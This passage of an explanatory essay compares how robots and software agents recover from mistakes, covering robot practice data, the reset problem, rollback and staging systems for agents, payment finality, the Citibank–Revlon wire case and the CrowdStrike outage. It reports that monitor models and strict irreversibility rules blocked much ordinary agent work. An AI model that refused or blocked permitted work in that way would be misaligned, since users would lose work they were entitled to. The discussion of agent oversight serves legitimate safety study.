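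In one of the company's long demonstrations, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. Levine told The Peterman Pod that it "screwed up a few times", for example by spilling coffee grounds, which it then wiped up with a cloth. But correction still depended on people, because a person gave the robot its next instruction about every five minutes, including the instruction to clean the machine.

Physical Intelligence has since used these practice attempts to train a more general model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations with autonomous attempts, including failed ones. People scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked any stretches containing mistakes, such as a failed grasp. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them, and at run time an operator can ask for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes.

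Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model matched the success rates of separately trained models on laundry, espresso and boxes. The model also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. If such results hold more widely, a company won't need to repeat every mistake on every robot, and it can spread the cost of one failed attempt over a whole fleet.

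People still handle some failures in commercial use. In February 2026, a company that packs orders with these models wrote on Physical Intelligence's website that a newer version had improved speed and success rates and meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". In October, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can train them on data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

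Levine said on The Peterman Pod that a major milestone would be a robot that starts out adequate in an unfamiliar home or factory and becomes reliable through its own experience there. The tests of Recap show the more modest result that a robot improves with practice when engineers organise and label that practice.

### The reset problem

Learning from mistakes takes more effort with a robot than with software. A developer can start thousands of copies of a software agent from the same snapshot and discard them when they fail. After a robot has folded a shirt, someone has to unfold it before the next attempt. Trial-and-error learning needs many attempts from suitable starting positions, but the physical world stays as the last attempt left it. Robotics researchers call this the reset problem.

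In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), Physical Intelligence describes a faster training method for short, delicate movements. The large model stays fixed, and a much smaller one learns from each attempt how to adjust the large model's movements. The company tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie and plugging in two kinds of cable. It made the most precise stage of each task up to three times faster.

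For one of these tasks, inserting an Ethernet cable, two hours of training produced only 15 minutes of robot data because resets and other overhead took up the rest. Even so, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

Longer tasks need more robot time. Each round of practice for box assembly consisted of 960 attempts. If every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests, one round would have taken 160 hours, not counting resets. Robots also wear out, and Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for maintenance and repair. Attempts also use up materials such as coffee. Levine said the office staff drank the espresso from the 13-hour run to avoid wasting it.

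Some mistakes also leave the robot unable to continue its task. A stationary arm that pushes a cup off the table can't pick it up from the floor. Researchers use the term safe exploration for the problem of letting a machine try new actions while avoiding damage and such dead ends.

Early projects reduced the problem by choosing tasks in which mistakes were easy to correct. QT-Opt, a 2018 system, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real attempts, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). An object that slips from a robot's grasp usually stays within reach, so the robot can try again.

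Other researchers tried to remove the need for a human helper. Amin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gupta, Yu and colleagues on "reset-free" learning, in which a robot learns several tasks together so that one task can prepare the scene for another. For example, a robot that practises both putting a cup on a shelf and taking it down doesn't need anyone to move the cup between attempts. But if the robot breaks the cup, no other task can restore it.

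Newer systems need far fewer attempts per task because they start from a model that already performs the task fairly well. Practice is also safer because the robot doesn't begin with random movements. The method for delicate movements restrains the robot further by penalising large departures from what the original model would do. But the reset problem remains. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Recap is "not fully autonomous" and relies on people for labels, corrections and resets.

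Simulation would avoid most of these costs. Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots should learn first from demonstrations and then by trial and error in simulation. Vedder also worked on π0.7, so researchers who built these systems together disagree about the best way forward. Levine doesn't object to simulation, but he told Automated in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that deploying robots and collecting real experience is easier than inventing technology to avoid it. The case for simulation is stronger for dangerous mistakes, such as scalding someone, which a robot can't be allowed to make while it learns.

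### Which household mistakes can be corrected

Levine's own examples show that correcting a mistake often involves more than trying again. He told Automated about a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away dirty. On The Peterman Pod, he described a test in which a robot dropped a plate and drove over it, hiding it from view, while its written memory listed the plate as clean. In a third case, a robot couldn't open the cutlery drawer, so it put the utensils in the oven.

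All three mistakes are easy to correct if someone notices them. But a dirty plate in a drying rack looks much like a clean one, and a plastic spatula in the oven may go unnoticed until someone turns the oven on. Levine's badly folded T-shirt is a favourable example because many household mistakes are harder to see.

Whether a mistake is correctable also depends on what the robot is holding and what is nearby:

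| Mistake | Possible correction | When correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a towel | Pick it up, and wash it if necessary | Almost never |
| Drops a sandwich | Clean the floor and make another | Someone slips on it first |
| Spills water on a laptop | Cut the power and dry it, or replace it | The only copy of a file is lost |
| Spills boiling water on a person | Cool the burn and get help | The burn leaves lasting damage |
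| Falls onto a child | Lift the robot and get medical help | The child suffers a serious injury |

A loose grip can cause any of the first four mistakes. A robot that drops one object in a hundred may be annoying when it sorts laundry but dangerous when it carries a kettle. Even the dropped sandwich is hard to fix. Levine said that starting over isn't enough, because the robot may also have to find a mop, and that handling such unusual cases in general is "basically equivalent to the entirety of the AI problem".

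The comparison with a child at the sink has a similar weakness. Parents accept the risk partly because they have put the sharp knives away and because a small child isn't strong enough to do much damage with a plate. A child also knows not to pour hot water on a younger brother. A robot with strong arms is comparable only if its makers limit its force, its owner limits what it handles, and its common sense is at least as good as a child's.

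### Whether one robot must meet the stricter standard

A household robot that folds towels and carries hot soup would make both correctable mistakes and mistakes that injure people. Suppose, for illustration, that it handles objects 200 times a day and makes a mistake one time in ten, which adds up to 7,300 mistakes a year. If 9,999 out of 10,000 mistakes are harmless or correctable and the remaining one injures somebody, the robot would injure about 0.7 people a year in each home, which no buyer would accept.

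If buyers would tolerate one injury per 1,000 robot-years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 730. Makers could reduce all mistakes equally, from one in ten to about one in 7,300. Alternatively, they could reduce only the share of mistakes that cause injury, from one in 10,000 to about one in 7.3 million. The robot could then keep making mistakes with towels as often as it does now, provided its makers can prevent similar mistakes around anything dangerous.

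Holding a robot to a stricter standard for dangerous tasks is easiest when those tasks are separate from its other work. The owner can forbid the robot to carry hot liquids, or the maker can add a separately engineered safety function, such as a protective stop, that limits harm whatever the main controller does. Separation is harder when the danger comes from the surroundings. Folding towels is low-risk until a toddler reaches between the robot's arms. The robot then has to meet the stricter standard even though its task hasn't changed.

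Levine accepts that robots must meet a higher safety standard in homes. On The Peterman Pod, he said companies could start sooner in more structured workplaces, where the robot may have only trained adults around it. But the robot would learn less from each hour there, he said, because there is less variety.

His plan to start small and grow is reasonable for improving skill, but a good record in the early jobs is weak evidence about rare injuries. By the formula used earlier for car crashes, 13 hours of making espresso without an injury rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one every four hours. Even a long record in a workplace without children would be no evidence of how the robot behaves around them.

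## The case that software agents can retry, roll back and be checked

Software largely avoids the reset problem that slows robots, because a computer can restore an exact copy of its files and databases. It can also hold an action until someone checks it. Supporters of this view conclude that a software agent can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as people catch or undo them before they cause a loss.

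Suppose a company has overcharged a customer by $40. Its software agent has to correct the billing code, add a $40 credit to her account in the customer database and email her about it. The database stores amounts in dollars, but the agent treats them as cents and enters 4000, so the customer gets a $4,000 credit. How much of this the company can undo depends on what it prepared beforehand and when somebody notices.

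### Trying the job on a copy

The safest place for the mistake is an isolated test environment with a copy of the code, a database of invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. The agent does the whole job there, and an automated test compares the credit with the overcharge. If they differ, the company deletes the environment and starts a new one. Nothing needs restoring, because the agent never touched the real code or database and no customer received the email.

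Testing an agent on a copy of a system catches a wrong amount only if a test checks the amount and the copy resembles the real system. If the test database stores cents and the real one stores dollars, the agent will pass the test and then get the amount wrong on a real account.

Even with isolation, the company still has to decide which results to move out of the test environment. In one test case from *Cordon*, the research design mentioned earlier, a cleanup command deletes a large number of files inside the folder the agent is allowed to use, so a barrier around the folder doesn't stop it.

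### Undoing changes to code and data

Programmers keep code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every version they commit. If an agent edits a company's billing code, the company can compare the edit with the old code, have a colleague review it before release, and bring back the old version if the new one fails. Git doesn't restore a customer's balance or recall wrong bills the new code has already produced.

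Git can also leave changes behind in the agent's own folder. *Cordon* compares rollback methods on five scripted failures, with 15 trials for each method. After each rollback, a test checked whether the agent could continue its work.

| Method | Leftover differences (median) | Work could continue | Rollback alone (median) | Whole recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 11 ms | 100 ms |
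| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 22 ms | 111 ms |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 | 4 ms | 179 ms |

The first two methods ignored new files that Git wasn't tracking. The third deleted these files but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon rolled back fastest, but its whole recovery took longest because it does most of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. All four were fast enough that the time hardly matters.

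A snapshot saves an entire disk or database at one moment, including files that Git doesn't track. Restoring last night's snapshot of the customer database would remove the $4,000 credit, but also every payment and order recorded since the snapshot. Snapshots are therefore better suited to an agent's private workspace than to a database that many people use.

A database transaction is more precise. It groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The agent opens a transaction, enters the credit, reads back the new balance and compares it with the overcharge. If the two don't match, the agent aborts the transaction, and the database discards the credit without affecting anyone else's work. The agent can't abort the transaction after committing it.

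A transaction in one database doesn't cover the code or the email. Protocols such as two-phase commit coordinate several systems by making sure all are ready before any commits. But *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) points out that this takes more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain. An agent may work on a job for an hour, which is a long time for other programs to wait for a customer's record.

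### Restoring the agent along with its files

Restoring the files isn't enough if the agent still believes that its discarded changes exist. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can then:

1. ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one;
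2. choose a checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong;
3. continue from the restored files and context, with the note added.

In the billing job, the note might say that the database stores dollars.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 software engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task had 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent couldn't see. Whenever the agent submitted its work, an automatic checker described the first requirement it had not yet met. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

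| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model screening every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the advantage in completion rate over starting again was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 tasks, the gain over simply continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

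In one task, going back to a point just before a mistake worked better than continuing or starting again. The task was to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but the agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it failed in 26 attempts. A third agent went back to the moment before the program ran, kept the repairs and finished the task.

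The parts of the system depend on each other, and an incomplete rollback can be worse than none. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks with no rewinding. It completed only 43.9% when the researchers restored the context but not the files, and 51.2% when they restored both but left out the note.

Automatic checks meant to catch software agents' mistakes can also prevent a lot of useful work. In the screening test, a small second model judged each action before it happened and blocked those it considered unsafe, which nearly halved GPT-5.4's completion rate. The test measured finished tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the blocks may have been right.

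AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so in the billing job it would restore the code but wouldn't reverse the credit or recall the email. It also relies on outside feedback to detect that the agent is stuck. In the test, the checker provided that feedback, but a real company might not notice a $4,000 credit for weeks. The researchers set no limit on time or tokens and don't report what the extra attempts cost.

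Rewinding also often fails. In a separate test, the researchers had the agent retry 50 failed runs, each from the same point. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without it.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, criticise AgentRewind for relying mainly on the agent to ask for a rewind. They also argue that it doesn't separate notes that remain true after a rollback from notes that don't. After a customer's credit is rolled back, for example, "the database stores dollars" is still true, but "the customer has received her credit" is false. Their system stores lasting facts about the environment separately from claims about its current state. A reviewing model also inspects the run at intervals, and sooner if the run looks risky. Across three benchmarks, the system raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

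### Compensating for finished steps

When a job involves several systems and takes a long time, its early steps may have to become final before the later ones begin. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise such jobs in 1987, which they called a saga. Chang and Geng explain that a saga divides the job into small transactions, commits each one as soon as it is done, and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. For the billing job, the pairs could be:

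| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Release the new billing code | Release the previous version | Any bills produced in between |
| Credit the account | Subtract the same amount | Two entries in the account history |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The first email |

If transaction Tⱼ fails in a saga of transactions T₁ to Tₙ, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the mail server rejects the customer's address in the third step, the system removes the credit and then restores the old code. The email is sent last, after the other steps have succeeded, because it has the weakest compensation.

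A saga offers less protection than a single transaction. Other people can see the intermediate results, so the customer may notice or spend the $4,000 credit before the system removes it. A saga also starts compensating only when a step fails. The database accepted the $4,000 without an error, so compensation would start only if a separate check caught the amount.

SagaLLM adds checks to the saga pattern. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings. Before booking anything, the system defines how to cancel each booking, including any fees. It stores booking references and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context, because they can drop out of that context during a long job. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and replans the affected part of the trip.

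Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, using Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on their own for comparison. In one problem, a family must coordinate a Thanksgiving dinner after a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive and served dinner 30 minutes late. o1's plan met the constraints but added half an hour to a drive because of possible traffic. SagaLLM recorded each person's position and constraints outside the model and had two small agents check the plan. The problem illustrates why a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own plan. But compensation here meant removing entries from a schedule, which is easier than getting a refund from an airline.

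*POLAR* tests an adaptation of SagaLLM's approach on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 trials for each of 18 combinations of model and business. Average scores were higher with the adaptation than without it in 7 combinations and lower in 11. For the model gpt-oss-120B in the shop, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The test suggests that recovery mechanisms can interfere with ordinary work, although the adaptation isn't the original system and the score measures how well the agent did its tasks, not how much harm it avoided.

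STRATUS, a system by Chen and colleagues for agents that repair faults in cloud services, measures the result of each attempted repair to decide whether to undo it. According to *POLAR*, it keeps a stack of the actions it has executed, which an undo agent can reverse starting with the most recent. Each attempted repair is a short transaction, which the system commits or reverses based on a measure of the fault's severity. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, describes this rule as serving as a rollback mechanism.

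In the billing job, a rule like this could roll back the new code if billing errors increased after its release. It would probably miss one wrong credit, because a single credit hardly changes any overall measure of the system's health. The stack could record the email but not reverse it.

### Holding the email back

Since no rollback can recall the email, the company can only stage it, holding it back until someone or something has checked it.

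Cordon combines staging with rollback:

1. The agent works on a shadow copy of its files. It can see its own changes, but nobody else can.
2. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content and the information that the agent used to write it.
3. When the agent has finished, the system checks the file changes and the waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. It asks a person for approval if the rules require it.
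4. If everything passes, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the actions. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole job can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message could leak the key. The system can block the message because its outbox entry records where the summary came from. A similar record could reveal that the email to the overcharged customer contains another customer's details.

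The researchers built 45 workflows, each containing a harmful action, and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. It also didn't reduce the agent's success rate on parts of two ordinary benchmarks. On one, the rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on the other it was 100% either way.

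The perfect score needs some caution because the workflows covered five kinds of risk that the system has rules for, such as leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. A $4,000 credit and an email about it break none of those rules. Somebody still has to compare the credit with the overcharge, and the outbox only gives them time to do so.

The added time depends on the approvals. An unprotected workflow took 25.6 seconds on average. When the system asked for approval and always received it, the average was 31.4 seconds, or 22.7% more. Without the waiting time, the workflows were about a quarter faster than unprotected ones, mainly because the system stopped harmful runs early, so ordinary jobs wouldn't get this saving. The wait for each approval works out to only 12 or 13 seconds, and a person who reads a code change carefully will need much longer.

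Staging also delays any work that depends on the result. If the agent has to ask the customer which account to credit, it can't continue until the company releases the question.

POLAR is stricter and refuses actions that have no known way to be reversed. People first list, for each tool, which other tool can reverse its effects and how completely. The system then gives each planned action a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that needs a costly compensating action scores lower, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence takes the lowest score among its actions, and the system blocks anything below 0.8.

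In the airline tests, this raised the average score of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered the scores of the two strongest. It helped in eight of the 18 combinations overall. In the billing job, it would block the email because nobody can unsend it, and the customer would never hear about her credit. Some irreversible actions are the purpose of the job, so a company has to check them rather than forbid them.

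### When a retry does damage

The simplest way to recover from a failure is to try again. This is safe if the first attempt had no effect, but a program often can't tell whether it did. Suppose an agent asks the database service to add $40 to a customer's balance, and the service does so, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets an error and tries again, so the customer receives $80 instead of $40.

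*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task at all. In the main tests, the fault was that the service completed the request but the confirmation got lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of the tasks normally. With the fault and plain retries, it recovered in only 21% of the cases it could otherwise handle, and 66% of all trials produced a duplicate effect. The figures for GLM-5.2, another commercial model, were similar.

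The usual protection is the key described earlier, which lets a service recognise a repeated request. In tests with two small open models, plain retries sent a wire transfer twice in 35% of trials, and keys reduced this to zero. But only three of the twelve simulated services recognised the keys. When the researchers extended support to all twelve, the two commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

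So most of the improvement came from changing the services, which the agent's owner may not control. Companies can sometimes get the same protection by designing the request differently. For example, a request to "set this credit to $40" is safe to repeat, unlike one to "add $40". Keys are less reliable for emails, because an agent that rewords its message on the second attempt may send the customer both versions.

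When a fault occurs also matters. Sah and colleagues compared plain retries with a method that checks the service's state before retrying, on four tasks in which a change could stop halfway.

| When the fault occurred | Recovery with plain retries | Recovery with a check first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

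Checking helped a great deal when the change was complete, but much less when it was half finished. In three of the four tasks, it never led to a recovery from a half-finished change. The agent may not be able to see the partial result, or may have no tool to repair it. The tests used simulated services with one fault per run, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real systems fail. The results do show that an agent that is good at a task can still recover poorly from an interruption.

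A compensating action is also a request to a service, so it can fail in the same ways as the original request. The agent may try to remove the $4,000 credit while the database is unavailable, or miss the confirmation and subtract the amount twice. If the customer has already spent the credit, the company has to ask for the money back. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as a separate category but haven't tested that category.

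### How common these functions are

Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to other agent abilities. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback, which the paper calls "the rarest capability".

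The 27 include systems that correct an agent's stored facts, systems that compensate for a half-finished job and systems that reverse effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues describe the last kind as "rarer still", although reversing a payment or a deletion matters most after a costly mistake. Their collection is not exhaustive and centres on memory, so it may leave out recovery tools from other fields.

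Some products already offer parts of what the research systems do. *Cordon* names OpenAI's Agents SDK and Codex CLI, LangChain and Anthropic's Claude Code among tools that control individual actions through lists of permitted actions, permission prompts or human approval. According to Chang and Geng, Amazon's Step Functions and Microsoft's Azure Logic Apps use ideas from sagas, but for workflows that people define in advance. Rubrik sells rollback for files and databases.

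But a permission prompt for one action is a weaker safeguard than a check of the whole job. Someone who sees only the email to the overcharged customer may approve it because it is polite and has the right address. They can notice the mistake only if they also see that the customer was overcharged $40 and credited $4,000.

There is also little evidence from everyday use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Apart from agents that operate cloud systems, it found only one study of agent applications in production.

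## The case that software failures can be just as permanent

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks that some software has to be as reliable as a self-driving car. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that self-driving had taken so long because, when failure can do great harm, a demonstration is easy to build but a product is hard. He said software engineering can have the same problem. A car crash may injure someone or worse, but in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be." A mistake in production code, the code that real customers depend on, may open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people.

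Patel found this surprising, because people often say self-driving was slow because its failures do so much damage. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be much harder to release. He presumably meant crashes, since drivers make small mistakes all the time. His two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. But 400,000 miles is roughly in line with the rate in Waymo's comparison, where human drivers had an injury crash about every 265,000 miles.

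Patel then pointed out that a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much faster than a person. At 30 miles an hour, 400,000 miles takes about 13,300 hours. A thousand copies of an agent running at once would work that many hours in just over half a day, so if each were as reliable as the driver, together they would make almost two serious mistakes a day. A thousand cars on the road all day would crash just as often, but a company can start another copy of an agent far more cheaply than it can build another car.

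Karpathy describes the work of making a system reliable as a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. If w is the work per nine, reaching a failure rate of p takes

work = w × log₁₀(1/p)

At the tolerable failure rates in the break-even table, the dish-washing robot needs about 0.3 nines, the coding agent 0.9, the payment agent 2.3 and the car 3. If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy's rule says, the payment agent would take about three quarters as much work as the car, even though its largest loss is 500 times smaller. But the dollar amounts behind those rates are invented, and Karpathy gave no measurements for his rule. He said his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla, and he wasn't sure which. A nine may also take more work for one kind of task than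 for another.

Karpathy limited his claim in two ways. It doesn't cover "vibe coding", casual programming in which people let a model write the code and little depends on the result. And when Patel argued that another copy of a model is much cheaper than another car, Karpathy agreed that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and said he would therefore expect software to spread faster. He conceded a lot about how quickly developers can change and distribute software, but how much harm they can reverse depends on what the software has done.

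### When a payment becomes final

A payment may become final within seconds or stay open to dispute for months, depending on how the agent pays.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank files the complaint under one of the card network's reason codes. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024), a guide to dispute-handling software, lists a limit of 120 calendar days for Visa's fraud codes. Chargeflow, which helps merchants with disputes, explains that the limit and its starting date depend on the type of complaint. Some delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders and travel, have a limit of 540 days.

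These rules cover particular complaints and don't give buyers a general right to undo a purchase. If an agent with permission to use a card orders 40 printers instead of four, nobody has committed fraud and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. The buyer can probably return the extra printers only if the shop's returns policy allows it.

A mistaken payment can also be irreversible in practice if reversing it would cost more than the payment itself. If the two sides can't agree, a dispute can go to arbitration, but Visa charges $600 for a ruling, according to Chargeflow, so arbitration makes no sense for a $40 payment.

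Other methods leave less time. The table shows the usual arrangements, though the details vary with the country and the operator.

| Method | When the payment becomes final | What the sender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Card | When the time limit for the type of dispute has passed | Ask the merchant for a refund |
| Bank wire | When the receiving bank has accepted it | Ask for the money back, or sue |
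| Instant payment | When it settles, normally within seconds | Ask for the money back, or sue |
| Blockchain transfer | When the network has confirmed it | Ask or sue, if the sender can identify the recipient |

Instant payments leave no time for a bank employee to stop a mistaken transfer. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, no operator can reverse a confirmed transfer, and the sender may not know who owns the receiving address. If nobody holds the key to that address, the money is permanently lost.

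### How Citibank got its money back

A court can order the recipient of a payment to return it, even after the payment system has finished processing it. Citibank sought such an order after a mistake in August 2020, when it was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders interest but also sent them the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money.

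*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes how Citibank sent the money by mistake. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to record the exchange in Citibank's software was to enter it as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and to direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. But the software sent payments to outsiders unless staff suppressed this. Citibank's rules required three people to review and approve the transaction, and the money still went out. No AI agent was involved, although one using the same software could have made the same mistake.

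Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the principal back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others who had received more than $500 million refused. They had a strong incentive to refuse, because Revlon was in such trouble that investors were trading shares of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value, and Citibank had just paid the lenders in full.

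People who receive money by mistake normally have to return it. The lenders relied on an exception in New York law, the discharge-for-value rule, which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The trial judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it because the loan wasn't due for another three years and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake. The loan agreement required advance notice of any early repayment, and Revlon hadn't planned one. All but one of the firms that kept the money had also just authorised a lawsuit that described Revlon as insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. It was filed about twenty hours after the wires went out. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that the judges wrote that letting the lenders keep the money would be a "huge windfall".

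| Date | Event | Days since the payment |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2020 | Citibank discovers the mistake | 1 |
| August 17, 2020 | Citibank's case begins | 6 |
| February 16, 2021 | The trial judge rules for the lenders | 189 |
| September 8, 2022 | The appeals court rules for Citibank | 758 |
| December 16, 2022 | A court filing shows an agreement with all ten remaining lenders | 857 |

The lawyers said about three quarters of Citigroup's mistaken payments to Revlon's lenders had been returned by the time of the agreement, according to Reuters' *Citi ends litigation with Revlon lenders over 500 million accidental payment* (2022). American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* reports that the judge dismissed the case after the last lenders agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million.

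It helped that Citibank knew who had the money, that a New York court had power over them, and that the sum justified years of legal fees. The court also kept the money from disappearing. In May 2021 the judge denied Citibank an injunction for the length of its appeal, but he left the existing restraining orders in force so that the bank could ask the appeals court for one, according to the court docket in Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Someone whose agent sends $10,000 to a stranger abroad is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

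The result also depended on the kind of mistake. Suppose a company is short of cash and decides to hold back payment on an overdue bill, but its agent pays it. A New York court might let the supplier keep the money, because the company owed it and the supplier had no reason to suspect an error.

In the break-even model, Citibank's mistake counts largely as a recovered failure, but with a very high recovery cost c. At 2% interest, the $500 million would have earned about $23 million in those 857 days, and Citibank also had to pay its lawyers.

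### When deleted data is gone

Deleting data often doesn't destroy it immediately. With soft deletion, a program hides a record but keeps its contents for a set retention period, during which someone can restore it. Backups may contain more copies, which expire on their own schedules. The deletion becomes permanent when the last usable copy is gone.

Whether a deletion is permanent can depend on how soon someone notices it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder on March 1. The recycle bin keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the company keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The bin removes the folder on March 31, and the last backup that contains it, from the night of February 28, expires on May 29. If the company discovers the loss on May 20, it can restore the folder, but without any changes made on March 1. If it discovers the loss in June, it can't recover the folder.

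These periods protect data only if whoever deletes the original can't also delete the copies. An agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access key, to work on a database. If the same credentials control the backups, one mistaken cleanup can remove everything within minutes, and the 90 days no longer help. Encryption adds another way to lose data, because deleting the only decryption key makes every copy unreadable.

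An agent can also destroy data by overwriting it. IT Brew describes an agent at a cleaning company that reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record, which could affect what the company pays out. The consultant who helped set up the agent later added a temporary store for new records, so that an employee can undo such a mistake.

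Longer retention gives a company more time to notice a mistaken deletion. It also leaves more old data for someone to leak.

### Messages and disclosures

A message usually can't be taken back once the recipient can read it. Some email services hold outgoing mail for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, and some office systems can withdraw an unread message from a colleague's inbox. Neither feature helps after a customer has opened the email.

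An error on a public web page is harder to correct than one in an email, because the publisher often doesn't know who has read the page and can't send them a correction. Search engines and archives may also keep copies after the publisher takes the page down. If an agent publishes the wrong profit figure for a listed company, investors may trade on it within seconds, and a correction won't cancel their trades.

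A disclosure cannot be undone once the wrong person has the information, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone or make that person forget it. In some cases, though, the owner can make the information useless.

| What leaked | What the owner can change | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Replace it | Anything someone copied while it still worked |
| Card number | Get a new card | The purchase history, if it leaked too |
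| Social Security number | Replace it, but only with difficulty | The name, birth date and records linked to it |
| Medical record | Nothing | The diagnosis |

Even a leaked password has to be replaced quickly to limit the damage. Suppose an agent posts the access key for a customer database on a public website, and the owner replaces the key an hour later. If someone's program found the key and copied the database within ten minutes, the new key protects only the data customers add from then on.

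Like the pedestrian's injury, a leaked diagnosis can't be undone with money. An employer or relative who has read it may treat the patient differently for years. The harm is just as permanent, although it may be much less severe.

### One fault on many machines

In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, whereas the break-even model assumes that failures happen one at a time. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but this didn't help computers that crashed at every startup before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Meanwhile, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

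The fault was easy to reverse on any one computer, but there were many computers to fix. If a company had 10,000 crashed machines and each repair took 15 minutes, twenty technicians working eight hours a day would need almost 16 days. Karpathy's point that bits are easy to change holds only while a machine can still receive them, because after that the repair is physical work.

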